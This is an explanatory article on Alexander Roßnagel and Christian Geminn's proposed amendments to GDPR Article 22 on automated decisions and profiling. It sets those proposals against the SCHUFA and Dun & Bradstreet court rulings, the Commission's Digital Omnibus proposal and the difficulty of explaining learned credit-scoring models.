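# Alexander Roßnagel on automated decisions and profiling under Article 22 of the GDPR

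## Who is Alexander Roßnagel, and what does Article 22 say?

Alexander Roßnagel is a German professor of technology law and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. Article 22 is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 25 May 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer makes about them with no human involved, such as the refusal of a loan. Roßnagel and his Kassel colleague Christian Geminn have argued since at least 2019 that the article covers too few of the decisions that harm people, and they have drafted new wording for it.

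The *data subject* is the person whose data someone processes. The *controller* is the company or authority that decides why and how to process them. *Profiling*, under Article 4(4) of the GDPR, is the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. *Scoring* means calculating the probability that a person will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. The GDPR doesn't define scoring, but Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG), which supplements the GDPR in Germany, does. Under its 2018 version, a business scores people when it uses such a probability to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them. A credit score is thus a product of profiling, but much profiling, such as sorting a website's visitors by their interests,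 doesn't involve a contract.

### Professor and commissioner

Roßnagel made his academic career at the University of Kassel, where he taught public law with a focus on technology and the environment. He led a research group there called provet (roughly, "project group for constitutionally compatible technology design"), and in 2005 he was one of three founders of the university's research centre for the design of information systems. According to the university's profile page, *Prof. Dr. jur. Alexander Roßnagel*, the idea behind this work is that in a society shaped by technology, legal aims such as freedom and self-determination come about only if engineers also build them into the systems. He held a senior professorship at Kassel from March 2019 to July 2022.

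The Hessian parliament elected Roßnagel data protection commissioner on 10 December 2020. He was spokesman for Forum Privatheit, a privacy research network, which announced the vote in the press release *Alexander Roßnagel wird Datenschutzbeauftragter des Landes Hessen* (2020). In it, he complained that companies and authorities know more and more about citizens, while citizens find it ever harder to see what happens to their data. His remedy, which he had taught at Kassel, was technical. He argued that if a system is incapable of an intrusion, nobody needs to forbid, pursue or punish it. Article 22 instead places a legal limit on systems that are technically capable of what it restricts, which may be one reason its exact wording matters so much to him.

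He took office on 1 March 2021 for an initial five years, which ran until the end of February 2026. The Hessischer Landtag's *Beschlussprotokoll* (2026), the minutes of a parliamentary committee on digital affairs, lists him as commissioner at the committee's meeting on 12 May 2026. The latest official confirmation is a staff chart from HBDI (2026), the German initials of his office, which lists him as its head as of 20 August. No sign of a successor has appeared since, so he very probably still holds the post in December 2026.

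His job is close to the subject of his writing. The same chart shows that one unit of his office supervises credit agencies, with SCHUFA given as the example, and another supervises banks. SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency, and lenders use its scores when they decide on loans. Complaints to the office about credit agencies rose from 503 in 2024 to 1,613 in 2025, according to HBDI's activity report, *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz und Achter Tätigkeitsbericht zur Informationsfreiheit* (2025). Complaints of all kinds rose from 3,839 to 6,070, so credit agencies account for about half of the increase. The credit agency figures include every sort of complaint, so they do not show how many people were fighting an automated decision.

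From 16 May to 31 December 2024 Roßnagel also chaired the Datenschutzkonferenz, where Germany's independent federal and state data protection authorities agree on common positions. The chair normally changes each January, but in 2024 the commissioner for Bremen gave it up because her state had elected her president of its audit office (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2024). Schleswig-Holstein filled in for a few months before Hesse took over. The conference issues resolutions and guidance, and its chairman cannot make his own reform ideas its policy. However, the resolutions it adopted in November and December 2025 include one on children's data in the GDPR and one on making IT manufacturers responsible, both subjects on which he and Geminn had proposed amendments.

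### Three texts written with Geminn

Roßnagel's views on Article 22 appear mainly in three publications he wrote with Geminn, so the positions in them are Geminn's too.

The first is an expert report dated 26 November 2019. The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), the federation of German consumer organisations, commissioned it ahead of the official evaluation of the GDPR due in 2020. In *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung aus Verbrauchersicht*, Roßnagel and Geminn (2019) proposed 28 changes to the regulation's text, several of them to Article 22. They also described deeper problems that small edits could not fix. In their view, the EU legislature had kept the basic concepts of data protection law from the 1970s and had declined to write specific rules for the most dangerous uses of modern technology.

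An open-access book, *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung verbessern* ("Improving the General Data Protection Regulation"), followed in 2020, published in Baden-Baden. It contains the detailed reasoning, and the two authors refer readers to it for anything their later paper only outlines.

The later paper, *Moving Data Protection Forward* (Roßnagel and Geminn, 2024), appeared in English in April 2024 and raised the number of proposed amendments to 33. Proposal 22 deals with Article 22, and proposals 13 and 17 with what controllers must tell people about automated decisions. Roßnagel and Geminn prefer new wording to waiting for the courts because, they write, a ruling from the European Court of Justice takes years and technology may have overtaken it by then, whereas "a single word from the legislator" could often settle the matter. Their point about delay is fair, but it also applies to legislation.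 The GDPR took more than four years to get from the Commission's proposal to adoption, and two more to take effect.

None of these texts has legal force, and only the EU legislature can amend the GDPR. Roßnagel had been commissioner for three years when the 2024 paper came out, and the paper lists that office as his affiliation. But it is a research paper in a series from the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research, not a ruling or guideline from his authority. In all three texts, the authors also write openly from the consumer's viewpoint. In 2019 they aimed to reduce the imbalance of power between providers and consumers. In 2024 they say that they respect the rights of controllers, but they did not set out to draft the compromise that a parliament might strike between lenders and borrowers.

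The 2019 report cites a fourth text, an article-by-article legal commentary on Article 22 by another jurist, Scholz. His views there count as Roßnagel's only where Roßnagel and Geminn adopt them.

### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

Suppose a woman applies for a €5,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank's software fetches her score from a credit agency, compares the score and the income she entered with the bank's thresholds, and refuses her within seconds. No employee has looked at the application. The bank is the controller and the woman is the data subject.

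Article 22(1) gives the data subject the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision produces legal effects for her or "similarly significantly affects" her.

- There must be a decision. Here it is the refusal.
- The decision must rest on automated processing alone. The software refused her by itself, so this condition holds as well. Had a loan officer studied the file and made up his own mind, paragraph 1 would not apply, even with the same score in front of him.
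- The decision must have a serious effect. A refusal arguably leaves her legal position as it was, because she had no claim to the money. But Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that the article covers. (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They guide its interpretation and do not themselves bind.)

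Article 22 is worded as a right, but it works as a ban. The Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that the data subject does not have to invoke it first. The words "including profiling" cover profiling only as one kind of automated processing on which a decision may be based, so they do not restrict profiling that leads to no such decision. Roßnagel mainly criticizes how much harm these conditions fail to cover.

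Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions, and a bank will usually rely on one of them. Under point (a), it may decide automatically if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant. The exception therefore depends on what counts as "necessary". The bank can argue that nobody can offer instant credit while staff read every file, and the applicant can reply that a loan does not have to be instant. Roßnagel and Geminn would delete this exception. Point (b) covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, provided that the law also contains suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion, and Germany has used this exception in Section 37 of the BDSG to let insurers settle certain claims automatically. Point (c) covers decisions to which the data subject has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on it, the applicant must have agreed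 to the automated decision itself, and submitting the form is not enough.

If the bank relies on the contract or on her consent, paragraph 3 says it must take suitable measures to protect her rights, including at least a way to obtain human intervention, to put her point of view and to contest the decision. She could write to the bank, say that the score reflects a debt she paid off long ago and ask an employee to look again. The employee must be able to change the result, or the intervention would serve no purpose, but he does not have to change it, and she gains no right to the loan. Paragraph 3 does not apply where a statute authorises the decision, because the statute itself must then provide the safeguards.

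Even where one of the exceptions applies, paragraph 4 bars the controller from basing the automated decision on the sensitive categories of data in Article 9, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. This paragraph would apply if the bank's software read the applicant's account statements and marked her down for payments to a clinic. The controller may use such data for these decisions only if the person explicitly consents to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it, and in both cases the controller must have suitable safeguards in place.

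### Articles 13, 14 and 15

A person can hardly contest a decision without knowing that a machine made it, so three further articles entitle her to information. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person herself, so the bank must inform her when she fills in the form. Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, as her score does, and the controller must then normally inform her within a month. Article 15 lets her request the information herself at any time, including after the refusal.

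All three contain the same wording. The controller must disclose that automated decision-making within the meaning of Article 22 takes place, and must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for her. It has long been disputed whether "logic involved" means a general description of the method or the actual reasons for her refusal. Because the wording refers back to Article 22, a narrow reading of that article also reduces what people can learn.

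### The 1995 predecessor

The core of Article 22 comes almost word for word from Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced in 2018. The directive already gave every person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that had legal effects for them or significantly affected them. It also had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

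Unlike the GDPR, the directive covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as creditworthiness, performance at work, reliability and conduct. The GDPR moved that idea into its definition of profiling, and Article 22 mentions profiling as a form of automated processing. The legislature added an exception for explicit consent, which allows more automated decisions. But it also strengthened protection by restricting the use of sensitive data and adding the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. The directive's only example of a safeguard had been arrangements that let people put their point of view. The directive also required member states to pass their own laws, as Germany did in an earlier version of the BDSG, while the GDPR applies directly. The two conditions that Roßnagel and Geminn most want to remove, the word "solely" and the requirement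 of a significant effect, date from 1995, when a bank customer would typically have applied for a loan in person.

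## How far does he think Article 22 protects people?

Roßnagel thinks Article 22 gives people little protection. He and Geminn begin their 2019 discussion of the article by remarking that what it allows matters more than what it forbids. They argue that it covers only a fraction of the harm that automated decisions do to consumers' fundamental rights, and that the EU legislature has therefore failed in its duty to protect those rights. Their examples of automated decision-making are personalised prices, AI-based health advice, estimates of a borrower's risk of default, smart homes, digital assistants, portfolio management for investors and self-driving cars. Some of these fit the argument badly, since a right to contest a car's decision to brake for a pedestrian, for example, would be of little use.

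### Three limits in paragraph 1

Article 22 applies to decisions, not to the processing that prepares them. A credit agency that gathers data about someone and uses it to calculate a score needs only one of the general grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Roßnagel and Geminn object that these grounds take no account of risk, since the same abstract test applies to a craftsman's list of customers and to a detailed profile of a stranger's finances.

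They also object to the word "solely", which excludes any decision made by a human from the article. In one situation they describe, several automated stages prepare a decision, and the person who finally makes it has no responsibility for those stages and may not even know the criteria. In the other, within a single organisation, an employee formally makes the decision but adopts the system's output unchecked, usually because he lacks the expertise to question it. This is plausible, but they cite no evidence of how often it happens, and much of their case for changing the article depends on it being common.

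The remaining limit is that a decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. According to the legal commentaries that Roßnagel and Geminn cite, Article 22 does not cover an online shop's automated decision that a customer must pay in advance instead of by invoice, or the refusal of particular contract terms. The commentators disagree about personalised prices, where a shop charges a customer more because it infers from her income, interests and preferences that she would pay more. Roßnagel and Geminn think the higher price should be enough for Article 22 to apply. They say the same of personalised advertising that pesters people, but that case is much weaker because the person has not lost money and can already object to direct marketing under Article 21.

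### The contract exception

Even if a decision meets all three conditions, Article 22(2)(a) allows it without the data subject's consent when it is necessary for a contract with her. Roßnagel and Geminn are thinking mainly of cases where a bank, landlord or seller agrees with a credit agency to contract only with people who have been through a credit check, which makes the check a condition of the contract. They argue that such an agreement cannot justify removing the ban at the data subject's expense.

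They go too far when they add that the applicant gets nothing in its place. Paragraph 3 gives her the right to human intervention and to contest the decision in these cases, as they point out themselves shortly afterwards. In 2024 Roßnagel and Geminn made the objection more precise, saying that the controller or a third party can "unilaterally declare the necessity" of an automated decision. Legally that isn't quite right either, because necessity is an objective test and a court can reject the bank's view. But the bank applies the test first, and the applicant has to find the time and money to challenge the result.

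In 2019 they proposed that the legislature either delete the exception or add the words "with the consent of the data subject" to it. By 2024 the only remaining proposal was to delete it.

### The 2024 redraft

Proposal 22 of the 2024 paper turns these objections into new wording. Read together with the explanation that follows it, the draft by Roßnagel and Geminn would change paragraphs 1 and 2 like this:

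| | Article 22 today | The 2024 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | The decision rests solely on automated processing | The decision rests on automated processing |
| Effect on the person | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | Significant effects |
| Contract | Allowed if necessary | Exception deleted |
| Statute | Allowed, with safeguards | Unchanged |
| Consent | Explicit consent | Explicit consent of an adult |

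Under the redraft, the bank whose website refuses a €5,000 loan within seconds could no longer say that it needed the software to offer the contract. It would need the applicant's explicit consent or a statute that allowed the decision. The redraft would change even more for a bank whose loan officer reads each file and decides for himself. Paragraph 1 doesn't cover his decisions today. Without the word "solely", a decision in which he gives weight to a score arguably rests on automated processing too, and the draft sets no minimum for how much the computer must contribute. On a strict reading, lenders would need consent for almost every loan.

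This goes further than Roßnagel and Geminn say they want. In their summary of the proposal, as in 2019, they target decisions that a computer prepares and a person adopts without review, before the person affected has had a chance to put her case. The draft has no clause limiting it to such decisions. It only deletes one word, so it also covers decisions that a loan officer has reviewed carefully. One advantage is that an outsider can find out whether a bank used a score far more easily than whether an employee thought about it. But the burden on lenders who do review their decisions properly would be considerable, and Roßnagel and Geminn do not discuss it.

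They also changed their minds about the effect a decision must have, without giving a reason. In 2019 Roßnagel and Geminn asked only for a detrimental effect, whereas the 2024 paper requires a significant one. The difference matters for their own examples, since an irritating advertisement or a slightly higher price is detrimental but hardly significant. The 2024 version also removes the comparison with legal effects, so a court would no longer have to ask whether losing the option to pay by invoice resembles losing a legal right. It might also exclude some decisions that are covered today, because any legal effect is now enough, however small, but a trivial automated fee might not count as significant.

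Roßnagel and Geminn want to stop companies from relying on a child's own consent to a risky automated decision, so their draft requires the "adult data subject's explicit consent". The word "adult" draws on the non-binding Recital 71, which says that such decisions should not concern a child. They explain that a parent or guardian could still consent, but their wording makes that doubtful, because a child whose mother agrees for him is still not an adult data subject. The draft also deletes the contract exception, which moves consent from point (c) to point (b), but it doesn't add the new letter to paragraph 3. Read literally, it would take the right to human intervention away from people who consented. A legislature could easily fix both errors, but they show that changing a word or two isn't always as simple as Roßnagel and Geminn suggest.

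### Token human involvement

Regulators had already dealt with part of the problem before the 2019 report. The EU's national data protection authorities worked together in the Article 29 Working Party until the European Data Protection Board replaced it in 2018. In their guidelines on automated decisions and profiling, revised in February 2018, the authorities said that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

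The employee whom Roßnagel and Geminn describe, who adopts the output unchecked and isn't able to judge it, fails every part of this test. They cite the same guidelines several times in their report, but not where they argue that a human signature puts a decision outside Article 22. The gap is therefore smaller than they suggest, but it remains because guidelines do not bind the courts and a refused applicant can rarely prove what the employee did. An employee who spends two minutes on each file and nearly always agrees with the software has some influence on the result, but nobody can say with confidence whether it is enough.

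The regulators were also less strict on prices than the 2019 report implies. Roßnagel and Geminn list them among those who would leave personalised prices and behavioural advertising outside Article 22, but the guidelines allow that a price can have a significant effect if it is so high that it effectively shuts someone out of a product or service. Advertising can have one if, for instance, it exploits a person's known vulnerabilities. Everyday price differences remain uncovered, and here the 2019 wording would have changed the law more than the 2024 wording.

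### The weight on consent

If the contract exception were deleted, a private company that wanted to make automated decisions would usually have to ask for consent. But elsewhere in the paper, Roßnagel and Geminn describe consent as weak protection, citing "take it or leave it" situations and people who give up important rights under direct or indirect social or psychological pressure. Someone who needs a loan and finds a consent box on the form is in that position.

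The GDPR gives the applicant some help because consent must be free. Under Article 7(4), a court must consider whether the company made the contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract did not require. If the bank offers no other way to apply, her consent may therefore be invalid, and the bank would have to provide one. But if a court accepts the consent, the redraft has done little more than add another box to tick. Her protection depends on whether she can have a person decide instead, on comparable terms, and the draft doesn't require that.

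To address weak consent, the authors suggest that a public authority should check and approve standard consent forms before companies use them, with stricter requirements for companies with a large market share. They would also forbid people to sign away certain rights. Proposal 24 lists these as access, rectification, erasure, restriction, data transfer and objection. It leaves out Article 22, and could hardly include it, since their own version of the article lets adults consent to automated decisions. The approval of forms would help most, but it appears among their general ideas for a revision and not among the 33 amendments.

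### The SCHUFA case

The most important test of Article 22 so far came from Roßnagel's own state. In July 2018 a woman applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 EasyCredit loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, indicating a "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank turned her down. She had no negative entries in SCHUFA's records. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the score came from a model made for EasyCredit, whose customers default more often than ordinary bank borrowers, and it was harsher than SCHUFA's standard score for banks.

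She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the figure and received general information about its methods. In October 2018 she complained to the Hessian data protection authority, asking it to order the agency to give her access to her data and erase some of them, as the Court of Justice of the EU records at the start of its judgment. The authority refused in June 2020 on the ground that SCHUFA had told her enough. She sued in July 2020, and Roßnagel inherited the lawsuit when he took office nine months after the refusal. He was Hesse's data protection commissioner by the time the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the case to Luxembourg on 1 October 2021. The defendant was the state of Hesse, represented by the commissioner, as Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden's *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2021) shows.

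The Wiesbaden judges asked whether SCHUFA makes decisions. The agency only calculates a score, and the bank decides about the loan. If only the bank's decision counts, Article 22 does not apply to SCHUFA, and the bank can't explain a score that it did not calculate. This would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, much as Roßnagel and Geminn had warned in 2019 when they wrote about decisions that several parties prepare in stages.

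On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice closed this loophole (case C-634/21) by giving "decision" a broad meaning that can include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was profiling and hence automated processing. Slides on the case by the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024) summarise the court's reasoning about the score's effect, which is that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application in nearly all cases. SCHUFA therefore makes an automated decision itself if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The score need not trigger the refusal by itself. According to Mondaq's *CJEU decides on use of automatically generated scoring values*, it is enough that the score makes the person ineligible in practice.

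The case then went back to Wiesbaden, where the main factual question was how much TeamBank relied on the score. The bank had confirmed that it requested the special score for every application, but argued that it also considered income, existing debts and other things. The court still found the reliance sufficient. On 19 November 2025, more than seven years after the woman applied for her loan, it held that SCHUFA's answers had been too general and that the Hessian commissioner must take action against the agency. She had won a better explanation, but this did not get her the loan. The commissioner may choose what action to take, as IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) reports.

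The judges allowed an appeal, including one directly to Germany's highest administrative court. It is unclear whether either side appealed. In its activity report for 2025, HBDI called the judgment a further but not final step in the proceedings.

### Which gaps the judgment closed

The ruling closes much of the gap between preparation and decision. An agency can no longer say that it merely supplies information, at least where lenders follow its scores. The ruling also makes the word "solely" less restrictive when two companies share the work. If the score itself is the decision, Article 22 still applies to SCHUFA even if a loan officer at the bank signs the refusal. The 2024 paper appeared four months after the judgment, but Roßnagel and Geminn do not mention the judgment in their explanation of proposal 22. They present the coverage of prepared decisions as something only their amendment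 would bring.

German courts have since defined the ruling's limits. In 2025 a Bavarian appeal court announced that it intended to dismiss an appeal by someone who wanted to stop the automated calculation of scores altogether. According to the headnote in Gesetze Bayern's *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), the reason was that a score no third party sees has no legal or other harmful effect on the person. Preparing a decision, by itself, thus remains outside the article, as Roßnagel and Geminn complain. In a similar case, published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the judges added that a court must examine each time whether a decision really depended on the score, so Article 22 does not support a general ban on scoring.

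That puts a burden on the applicant, who seldom knows how her bank reached its decision. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) lightens this burden by presuming that a company which pays for scores also relies on them, unless the other side proves the opposite. One regional court cannot settle the question for other courts, but if they follow, this would help people in the applicant's position more than changing the definition of "decision".

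The judgment leaves other gaps open. It concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it does not directly decide cases where an employee adopts the output of his own employer's software. In those cases, the applicant still has to rely on the regulators' guidelines. The refusal of a loan was serious enough under the existing test, so the Court had no reason to lower the threshold for payment options or prices. The judgment also left the contract exception in place.

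### The Commission's proposal of November 2025

On the day of the Wiesbaden judgment, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in the opposite direction from what Roßnagel and Geminn propose. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill to simplify several EU digital laws, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists under 19 November 2025. The Commission would keep the three exceptions, but the article would set out when a controller may make automated decisions instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also add that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

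The Commission's addition matters most because it would remove an applicant's best argument against the contract exception, which is that the bank could have asked an employee to read her file. Roßnagel and Geminn would delete the exception because they think it favours the bank too much, while the Commission would resolve the main uncertainty about it in the bank's favour.

The new sentence structure has also drawn criticism. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's chambers of labour, wrote that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The difference is partly one of form, since "only if" can forbid as much as "not unless". But courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they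 may be less strict with a list of permitted cases.

The member states seem to have been unconvinced. The presidency of the Council, where their governments negotiate, circulated a revised version on 20 February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the first compromise text no longer included the change to Article 22. The European Parliament was still working on the bill's personal data provisions at the start of April, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bill's progress since then is uncertain. Unless the negotiations went unusually fast, the 2016 wording still applied in December 2026, and the Commission's change may never become law.

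No public response by Roßnagel to the Commission's wording has been found. The HBDI activity report that he signed in February 2026 has a chapter on cutting bureaucracy in data protection, in which he warns against two kinds of false relief. He argues that abolishing company data protection officers would only seem to help companies, because they would still have their other duties but nobody who knew them well. Moving supervision to the federal level, he argues, would help a few large companies but harm small ones and citizens. He does not mention Article 22.

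## What does he think people must be told about an automated decision?

Roßnagel and Geminn think a controller should give people three kinds of information. It should describe in advance, in general terms, how it makes decisions. It should explain on request how it treated a particular person, and give its reasons if that person contests the decision. They proposed wording for each of these in 2019, and their 2024 paper repeats it almost unchanged.

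| | In advance (Articles 13 and 14) | On request (Article 15) | After a complaint (Article 22(3)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording today | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | The same | Human intervention, a chance to put one's view and to contest the decision |
| Dispute | How detailed the information must be | Whether a general description is enough | Whether the controller must give reasons at all |
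| Proposed addition | "including the criteria for the decision and their weighting" | The same | "an explanation of the reasons for the decision" |

### Information in advance

Under the proposed wording, the bank that offers €5,000 loans on its website would have to tell applicants which criteria it uses and how much each one counts. It might explain that it looks at their credit score, income and existing debts, and that the score matters most. It would also have to describe the possible legal and factual consequences, intended or not, such as a refusal or a higher interest rate.

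Roßnagel and Geminn judge such information by whether it enables a person to adapt her behaviour to meet the decisive criteria, or at least to see why the decision goes against her. Otherwise, they argue, she is at the mercy of an algorithm she cannot understand. Information given before the decision can help her adapt, for instance by showing that she should pay off an overdraft before she applies for credit, but it can't explain a refusal that hasn't happened yet. She also can't change some criteria, such as her age or a default from three years ago, even if the bank clearly explains how much they count.

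The draft also deletes the reference to Article 22(1) and (4) from the duty to inform. Roßnagel and Geminn worry that if the reference stayed, controllers might think they need not inform people about decisions that paragraph 2 permits. This worry seems exaggerated, since paragraph 1 also describes those decisions. The deletion could have a larger effect, which they do not discuss, because the duty to inform would no longer depend on the narrow conditions of Article 22. A bank might then have to explain its scoring even when a loan officer makes the final decision.

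Companies often describe every conceivable future use of data in one long privacy notice when a customer signs up. Roßnagel, Geminn and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the General Data Protection Regulation*, object that the customer will not remember the notice when the company collects the data, perhaps years later. They want her to be informed immediately before collection, while she can still decide against it. The 2024 draft would therefore limit the information to "current" processing, so that vague hints about future plans no longer count. In return, it would let controllers inform people only on request in everyday, mostly offline dealings, provided among other things that no profiling or automated decision takes place.

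Roßnagel and Geminn propose a separate notice about the extent, contents, goals and purposes of profiling, even if no automated decision follows. An online shop that sorts its visitors by their interests would have to tell them so. The aim is to let people choose a service that profiles them less, though this only helps if such a service exists.

### An answer about one person

Article 15 repeats the words of Articles 13 and 14, so a company can argue that a general description satisfies it too. Roßnagel and Geminn think a person who asks should instead get an answer about herself, including which of her characteristics mattered and how much. They want this to apply even when software only prepared the decision. The loan applicant would learn that the bank considers existing debts and that her own debt of, say, €3,000 counted heavily against her.

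Their draft doesn't secure this, because it inserts the same phrase about criteria and weighting into Article 15 as into Articles 13 and 14 and doesn't mention the individual case. A bank could send the applicant the same paragraph before she applies and after it refuses her, and claim both times to have followed the new wording. Adding "in the data subject's case" would have made their intention clear.

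### Reasons after a complaint

Article 22(3) does not mention reasons, but Recital 71 lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards. Legal commentators disagree about whether the recital is enough to read a duty to explain into the article, and the proposed addition would settle this. Roßnagel and Geminn expect the explanation to show which standards the controller applied and which points decided the person's case. Where possible, the controller should also tell the person what would have led to a positive decision.

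This last idea is probably the most useful for applicants, because they would learn what they could do differently. However, it appears only in the authors' reasoning, not in their draft. Because of the draft's numbering error, people who consented would not get an explanation. The explanation also comes late, since an applicant needs the reasons to judge whether a complaint is worth making. She could ask for them under Article 15 first, but only if that article entitled her to a personal answer.

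### When three companies share a decision

Roßnagel and Geminn describe a chain in which credit agency A builds a profile of a consumer, firm B calculates a score from it, and online retailer C's software uses the score to decide whether she gets credit or how she must pay. They want each company to tell her about its own part and its links to the others, even if it only helps to prepare the decision.

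Suppose C refuses to let her pay by instalments. A would have to tell her what it had recorded, such as three late payments, and that it had passed the profile to B. B would have to explain which of these entries it used, how it weighted them, what score she got and that it sent the score to C. C would have to tell her what score it required and whether it considered anything else, such as the size of the order. From these answers, she could find out whether she was refused because of a wrong entry at A, a harsh formula at B or a high threshold at C. If B only processed the data on C's behalf, C would also have to give her B's part of the explanation.

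Under the SCHUFA judgment, B must already explain its logic if C draws strongly on B's score. A only supplies the profile, so it probably doesn't have to. The draft would not fully change that, because it puts the duty to ensure complete information into Article 26, which covers only joint controllers, meaning companies that decide together why and how they process data. A, B and C may each decide this separately, so the duty may not apply to the example Roßnagel and Geminn wrote it for. The proposed notice about profiling would apply to A and B in any case, but it doesn't include criteria and weights.

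### The Court's ruling on explanations

A dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month led the Court of Justice (CJEU) to decide how much a company must explain under Article 15. An Austrian operator had refused the contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had told her too little, or at least had not justified withholding more. The agency sent nothing more, and the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling.

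CK sued again, and the Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert recommended disclosing the data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also recommended giving CK a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

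The CJEU did not adopt this list in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that a person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data, and of the result. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because she could not be expected to follow either.

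Much of this agrees with what Roßnagel and Geminn wrote in 2019. They argued, quoting the EU regulators' guidelines, that complexity is no excuse for poor information, and the CJEU held that it does not release a controller from the duty to explain. The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, but Roßnagel and Geminn wanted to give people that information only after a complaint. The Court reasoned that people must understand a decision before they can properly contest it, so it found the right to reasons in Article 15. This makes the proposed addition to Article 22(3) largely unnecessary for decisions that Article 22 covers, and the applicant gets her reasons earlier.

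The Court did not require companies to disclose weights, so the draft still goes further than the law on this point. But disclosing weights may not explain a decision. Dun & Bradstreet could have listed its criteria, added that they all counted equally, and claimed to comply with the draft, and CK would still not have known why she was refused. Such an answer would have failed Roßnagel and Geminn's practical test, so the test would have been worth including in the text of the article.

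### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had withheld information on the grounds that it was a trade secret. Under Recital 63, a person's right of access should not harm trade secrets or intellectual property, but protecting them must not lead to a refusal of all information. Roßnagel and Geminn object that the recital sets only a minimum, because a company can meet it by revealing one harmless fact and then decide for itself how much more to disclose.

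They would add a binding paragraph to Article 12 requiring "the highest possible level of information" that still protects the secret. One method they suggest is adding noise, which means deliberately blurring the secret parts. A bank might state, for example, that income accounts for between 20% and 30% of its score instead of giving the exact figure. That seems a sensible compromise as long as the bank makes clear that the figure is a range. If it altered the numbers without saying so, the applicant would receive a false explanation, which would be hard to reconcile with the Court's insistence on the principles actually applied.

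Their draft lets the company judge how much it can reveal. Under the CJEU's ruling, a controller that believes a trade secret stands in the way must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The ruling can be more generous to applicants than the draft, because the draft always preserves the secret, while a court that weighs the interests may allow partial or full disclosure. The draft could still complement the ruling, because the Court did not set a standard for how much information should remain when the secret prevails.

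The ruling also creates work for authorities like Roßnagel's. If credit agencies claimed secrecy in even a modest share of the complaints against them, checking each claim would require staff who understand statistical models.

### Complex learned models

Roßnagel and Geminn admit that self-learning systems will make it hard for controllers to explain automated decisions. They see this as a reason to state in a recital that complexity is no excuse for failing to explain a decision. But they do not explain how a company should list the weights of such a system, and it is doubtful that a company always can.

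The weights in a traditional scorecard are easy to explain because they are the fixed numbers of points the lender adds or subtracts for each characteristic. A learned model may instead weigh the same fact differently depending on what else is recorded about the person. Suppose a lender requires 70 points. Its model would give an applicant 80 if she had neither moved house nor started a new job recently, and still 80 if she had done only one of these, but 50 if she had done both. She has done both, so the lender refuses her.

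Moving house has a weight of zero for most people, but for her it is 30 points, because she would have scored 80 if she had stayed where she was. A widely used method, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the two facts in each possible order and averages the results. Moving doesn't lower her score if it is added before the new job, but lowers it by 30 points if it is added afterwards, so its average contribution is 15 points. The new job also gets 15. These figures add up to the 30 points she lost, but she might conclude from them that staying in her old flat would have raised her score only to 65, which is still too low, when it would in fact have got her the loan. A real model may combine hundreds of characteristics in this way, and a short list of weights then leaves out much of what determined the result.

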